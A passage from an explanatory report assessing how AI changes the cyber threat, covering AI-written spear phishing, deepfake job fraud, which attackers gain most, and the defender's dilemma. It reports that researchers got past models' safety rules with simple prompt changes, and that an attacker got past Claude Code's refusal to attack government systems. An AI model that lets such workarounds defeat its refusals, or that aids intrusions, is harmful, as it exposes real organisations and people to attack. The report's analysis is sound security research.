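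This is a forecast, which the NCSC calls "likely" rather than certain. But it would take less capable AI than Mercer and Watson's question was about. Old industrial equipment can stay in service for decades, and its owners often can't patch it without shutting something down. Flaws can therefore stay open long after their details are public, so an attacker doesn't need a model that can discover new ones. Even the GPT-4 agent that Rohlf described, which found other people's exploits and ran them, might be enough against a water company's old pump controller if the attacker could reach it.

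## Who gains most from AI: novices, skilled attackers or defenders?

Attackers with moderate skills have probably gained the most so far. They know enough to spot an AI model's mistakes, and the model does work they could not have paid people to do. Novices have gained mainly in phishing, which a model can now handle almost from start to finish. Defenders benefit too, but they must be more careful about letting AI act alone, because its mistakes could shut down the systems they protect. Mercer and Watson made claims about all of these groups in 2024 but did not rank them.

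### Phishing and the stolen password

Mercer and Watson thought AI was already particularly useful to attackers for choosing spear-phishing targets and writing to them. The weaknesses they saw in AI-written code matter much less here, because a recipient may still click a link in an email that contains an odd sentence, whereas one wrong line may stop a program from running.

CrowdStrike's 75% figure for malware-free intrusions in 2023 helps explain why phishing matters so much. An intruder who logs in with an employee's password looks a lot like the employee, and antivirus software has no malicious file to scan. Mercer and Watson wrote that serious criminals found malware-free attacks more lucrative. The 75% also includes intrusions that used bought or leaked passwords, so it doesn't measure phishing alone.

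By 2025 the share was 82%, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Mercer and Watson had suggested that generative AI might shift the balance back towards malware. If intrusions were counted the same way for both figures, that hadn't happened by 2025.

### AI against human experts

In February 2026 Heiding, Lermen and colleagues reported an experiment on 101 people in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*. They recruited volunteers around universities by offering a $5 gift card or donation, and told them to expect "targeted marketing emails". Each volunteer gave an affiliation and a field of work. An AI agent then searched the web for that person, usually stopping after two to five sources, and compiled a profile, which was accurate in 88% of cases. An LLM used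 the profile to write an email containing a link.

Generic scam emails got 12% of people to click. Emails written by human experts and emails written by AI alone each got 54%, and emails written by AI with some human help got 56%.

This supports Mercer and Watson's view of phishing and goes further, because the AI did the research and the writing without help. But the gap between 12% and 54% is mostly due to personalising the message, since the human experts also reached 54%. CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-written phishing emails than on traditional ones. Microsoft's figure may come from the same experiment, as 54 is exactly 4.5 times 12, so counting it as separate evidence is risky.

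The experiment was also small. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error is nearly 20 percentage points either way, so AI could be somewhat better or worse than the experts. People who have just signed up for emails from a study may click more readily than a pump engineer at work, and clicking a link doesn't necessarily give the attacker a password. However, the models date from 2024, and attackers now have better ones.

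The larger change is in cost. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. They bypassed the models' safety rules with simple changes to the prompts, and the models never refused to research a target. A novice who could not have hired an expert can therefore send emails of roughly expert quality.

### Deepfakes

Mercer and Watson did not discuss deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or audio that pass for real. The published description of Watson's podcast episode, ICCT's *What does AI mean for the security space?*, does not mention deepfakes or give any of his opinions, so he has no known position on them.

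CSIS describes Jasper Sleet, a North Korean group whose members get remote jobs at Western technology companies under false names. They use AI to create pictures of invented people and deepfakes to disguise themselves in video interviews. Once hired, they use coding assistants to keep up with three or four jobs at once. The employer willingly gives them login details, so this form of social engineering doesn't require phishing.

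### What beginners and experts get out of it

Mercer and Watson called LLMs "both a coding teacher and assistant" that makes it easier for beginners to write malicious software, but they also thought generative AI worked best in the hands of an expert. They explained this partly by the model's role, since whether it directs the work or assists with it depends on the user's skill and the difficulty of the task. A beginner who asks for ransomware may get a script that fails and not know why, while an expert can ask for one function and fix it.

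Mercer and Watson cited the NCSC's assessment for their claim about beginners, so they agree with it partly because they relied on it. The assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out in January 2024 and covered the following two years. It includes a table of how much AI would improve each type of attacker's abilities, on a scale where plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate" and below "significant".

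| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised criminals | Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
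| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The claims about skill are largely compatible, since novices start "from a low base" and can improve the most yet still end up well behind skilled attackers. The NCSC thought that highly capable states were best placed to use AI in advanced attacks, because they had the money, the experts and perhaps enough malware to train a model on.

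The row on malware is harder to explain, because the NCSC rated the improvement for novices as moderate but wrote elsewhere in the assessment that any limited gain in malware and exploit development would probably go only to attackers who were already capable. Perhaps it expected novices to benefit by buying AI-enabled tools, since it thought capable groups would almost certainly sell them to anyone willing to pay.

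CSIS reports that CrowdStrike later judged moderately resourced attackers "highly likely to benefit the most" from AI. Its examples are North Korea and Akira, a criminal group that has hit more than 250 organisations. These attackers can test and use a model's output, but they used to lack the people to match the speed and scale of the best groups. The NCSC had expected this middle group to gain least in malware and exploits, but its forecast ran only to 2025. It also assessed improvement in each skill, while CrowdStrike considered who would benefit most overall.

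The cases CSIS describes fit CrowdStrike's view fairly well. In 2025 and 2026 one capable person broke into nine Mexican government agencies, using Claude Code and ChatGPT to explore hundreds of servers and refine exploits quickly. Claude Code refused at first, but the attacker got around the refusal and was attacking live systems within 40 minutes. The attacker still directed every stage. By contrast, two types of ransomware, FunkLocker and RALord, had the same encryption flaws because both came from templates that WormGPT had generated, and their makers evidently didn't notice the flaws.

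Kate, a technical director at the NCSC, made a similar point to Powell in a 2026 interview for BCS, the British professional body for IT. She said that some recent attacks had apparently been "vibe coded" (written by describing the program to an AI), and that defenders had caught them quickly because the attackers lacked expertise. She added that AI was mainly making attacks faster and had not yet made them noticeably more sophisticated.

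The middle group's advantage may not last, because it depends on models making mistakes that a person has to catch. Models like Mythos Preview, which took over AISI's simulated network without help, need less checking. If novices get access to models that good, their lack of skill will matter less.

### Crude attacks on a huge scale

The mass attacks that Mercer and Watson called "spray and pray" don't require much skill. Attackers can use a ready-made kit such as Metasploit to help build malware for known flaws, and a few targets will not have installed their updates. Mercer and Watson thought AI could raise the return on such attacks, partly by adding some simple social engineering.

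The numbers in this example are invented. An attacker targets 100,000 people, succeeds with 0.01% of them and takes £500 from each victim. The campaign costs £3,000.

| | Victims | Income | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | £5,000 | £3,000 | £2,000 |
| AI doubles the success rate | 20 | £10,000 | £3,000 | £7,000 |
| AI cuts the costs to £1,000 instead | 10 | £5,000 | £1,000 | £4,000 |
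| Defenders halve the original success rate | 5 | £2,500 | £3,000 | –£500 |

Doubling the success rate more than triples the profit, because the costs stay the same. Even then, 99.98% of the targets are unharmed. To earn more, the attacker only needs malware that works slightly more often or costs less to send, even if it isn't good. The last row is more encouraging, because a modest improvement in defence makes the campaign pointless. Real margins may also be thin. Heiding and colleagues cite a 2016 simulation in which phishing paid so poorly that only people with a strong taste for risk would bother.

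It isn't clear that the expected surge in attacks has begun. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024, according to CSIS, but that number would rise even if the total number of attacks stayed the same, as long as more attackers started using AI. The journalist Alexander Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (September 2026) that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, with no comparable rise in attacks so far.

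The NCSC still expects one. Its Annual Review for 2026 includes *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, which says AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks. Horne's forecast about old technology in critical infrastructure, reported by RUSI, is similar to Mercer and Watson's warning because both concern known flaws and large numbers of targets. They advised defenders to prepare for more attacks and for less time between the announcement of a flaw and its use. That time can already be very short. CSIS reports that attackers now start scanning for a new flaw within minutes of its publication.

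### The defender's dilemma

Mercer and Watson linked the volume of attacks to the "defender's dilemma", which is that a defender has to stop every attack because an attacker needs to succeed only once. For example, if each of a water company's 500 employees has a 99% chance of ignoring a phishing email, the chance that all 500 ignore it is less than 1%.

The dilemma is most convincing as a description of how attackers get in. Once inside, an intruder has to avoid notice at every step, and defenders may need to notice only one of those steps. In Mercer and Watson's own example of a sophisticated attack, attackers tried to put a backdoor into XZ Utils, an open-source program, which would have compromised Linux servers around the world. The backdoor passed the checks before release, but a Microsoft engineer found it while monitoring performance. CSIS recommends building on this advantage with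 layers of security, so that one stolen password or one flaw doesn't expose the whole network.

Attackers and defenders have been competing since the late 1980s, and Mercer and Watson expected both sides to adopt AI. In the worst case, they wrote, only AI-driven defences could counter AI-created malware, and human expertise would no longer limit the pace of the "cyber-AI arms race". They thought this depended partly on how fast AI improved, and mentioned experts who thought GPT-4 might be near the limit of what its training data allowed. Later models are far more capable than GPT-4, so that is no longer a reason to doubt the worst case.

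They chose phishing as an example of how the same skill helps both sides. An LLM can imitate a supplier's writing style, but it can also detect manipulative language or a slight change in tone. Heiding and colleagues tested this too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and flagged no legitimate email as phishing. Models did better when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked about its intention. The result is promising, but 381 emails are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of just under 1%. At a company that receives 100,000 legitimate emails a day, that rate could mean hundreds of false alarms a day.

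AI can also make defenders' work harder without attackers doing anything. Mercer and Watson worried that programmers who relied on GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant with 1.3 million paying subscribers in early 2024, would put more bugs into ordinary software. They also feared that new programmers might never learn to catch them. Their evidence included a projection that the share of code that developers reverse or rewrite within two weeks would double between 2021 and 2024. That was a forecast about early tools, but the concern is reasonable because a company that writes software faster also has more to check.

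### Why defenders can't simply copy attackers

Ciaran Martin, who founded the NCSC and led it until 2020, has tried to explain why cyber attacks have done a lot of harm but have not caused a catastrophe. Computer Weekly's *Ciaran Martin* (2025) sets out the three principles behind his answer:

- Computer systems that people's safety depends on, such as air traffic control, tend to have fail-safes.
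- The most dangerous capabilities have stayed with the most capable actors, who tend to be fairly rational and wary of escalation.
- Code that somebody can use to do harm can usually do some offsetting good as well.

Watson thinks AI doesn't affect the fail-safes but calls the other two principles into question. He worries most that powerful tools are becoming available to new people. He said AI greatly reduces the cost of doing something disruptive, though it provides no "magic new tools".

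He is still optimistic about defence. Attackers scan for vulnerabilities to exploit them and defenders scan to patch them, and he thinks this has to favour defenders on the whole. Asked who has the advantage now, he said it was too early to tell. Martin also works for companies that invest in or sell cyber security, which gives him an interest in the technology's success, though it doesn't make him wrong.

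Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, was more pessimistic in September 2026. As Alexander Martin reports, Chismon argued that attackers get a clear signal of success, such as a working exploit, which automated tools are good at pursuing. Defenders often have no such signal. Attackers also lose little when an attack fails, whereas a bad patch or firewall rule can bring down the defender's own systems. Chismon wrote that to some directors, such a blunder would look much like an attack. He concluded that somebody has to approve every step and take responsibility for it.

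The two men are partly talking about different jobs. Searching code for flaws gives a fairly clear result and doesn't interrupt work, so AI can help defenders there almost as much as it helps attackers. Installing the fix on a water pump that is in use is much riskier. AI may therefore help defenders find flaws much faster than they can fix them, and attackers who run the same search have the advantage until defenders catch up.

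Some defenders will also do better than others. In May 2025 the NCSC warned of a growing divide over the next two years between organisations that could keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that fell behind. A bank with a large security team can test an AI tool before relying on it, but a small water company may not be able to afford such tests.

### Watson's proposed remedy

Mercer and Watson thought defenders could stay ahead only if the AI and security communities worked together more. They found that much of the research took place "in pockets". Some researchers built LLM tools that were no better than existing ones, which made others sceptical, while specialists with advanced security tools sometimes overlooked what an LLM could add. Mercer and Watson wanted the two fields to agree on terminology, share good practice on ethics and security, and prioritise research that people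 could use.

Mercer and Watson drew on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. Researchers in that field had used generative AI to build a simulator that showed realistic results of an action, and then trained other AI systems inside it. A similar simulator could suit cyber defence, because an AI defender could make its mistakes there instead of on a live network. That would ease Chismon's problem somewhat, as long as the simulation was realistic enough. Mercer and Watson did not spell out this application, but Watson's work for GCHQ on synthetic environments and simulated users suggests a similar approach.

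The Turing Institute has since started a programme along these lines, as part of the grand challenge Watson was appointed to direct. In *Turing Institute Develops AI Cyber Tools to Defend Critical National Infrastructure*, Greenberg quotes its researchers as wanting to "shift the balance of power towards defenders". They plan to bring together researchers, government, industry and infrastructure operators. A new laboratory will develop and test AI agents for both attack and defence, and the institute is also working on standard tasks for comparing them.

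The programme's most concrete project is Smoke and Mirrors, a tool that uses AI to build a virtual copy of an industrial control system. An operator can put a suspicious file into the copy, where any malware should behave as it would on real equipment, and get a report on how it works and what it targets without risking the real system. But sophisticated malware often includes features to resist analysis, so the tool will be useful only if the copy is realistic enough that the malware doesn't detect it.
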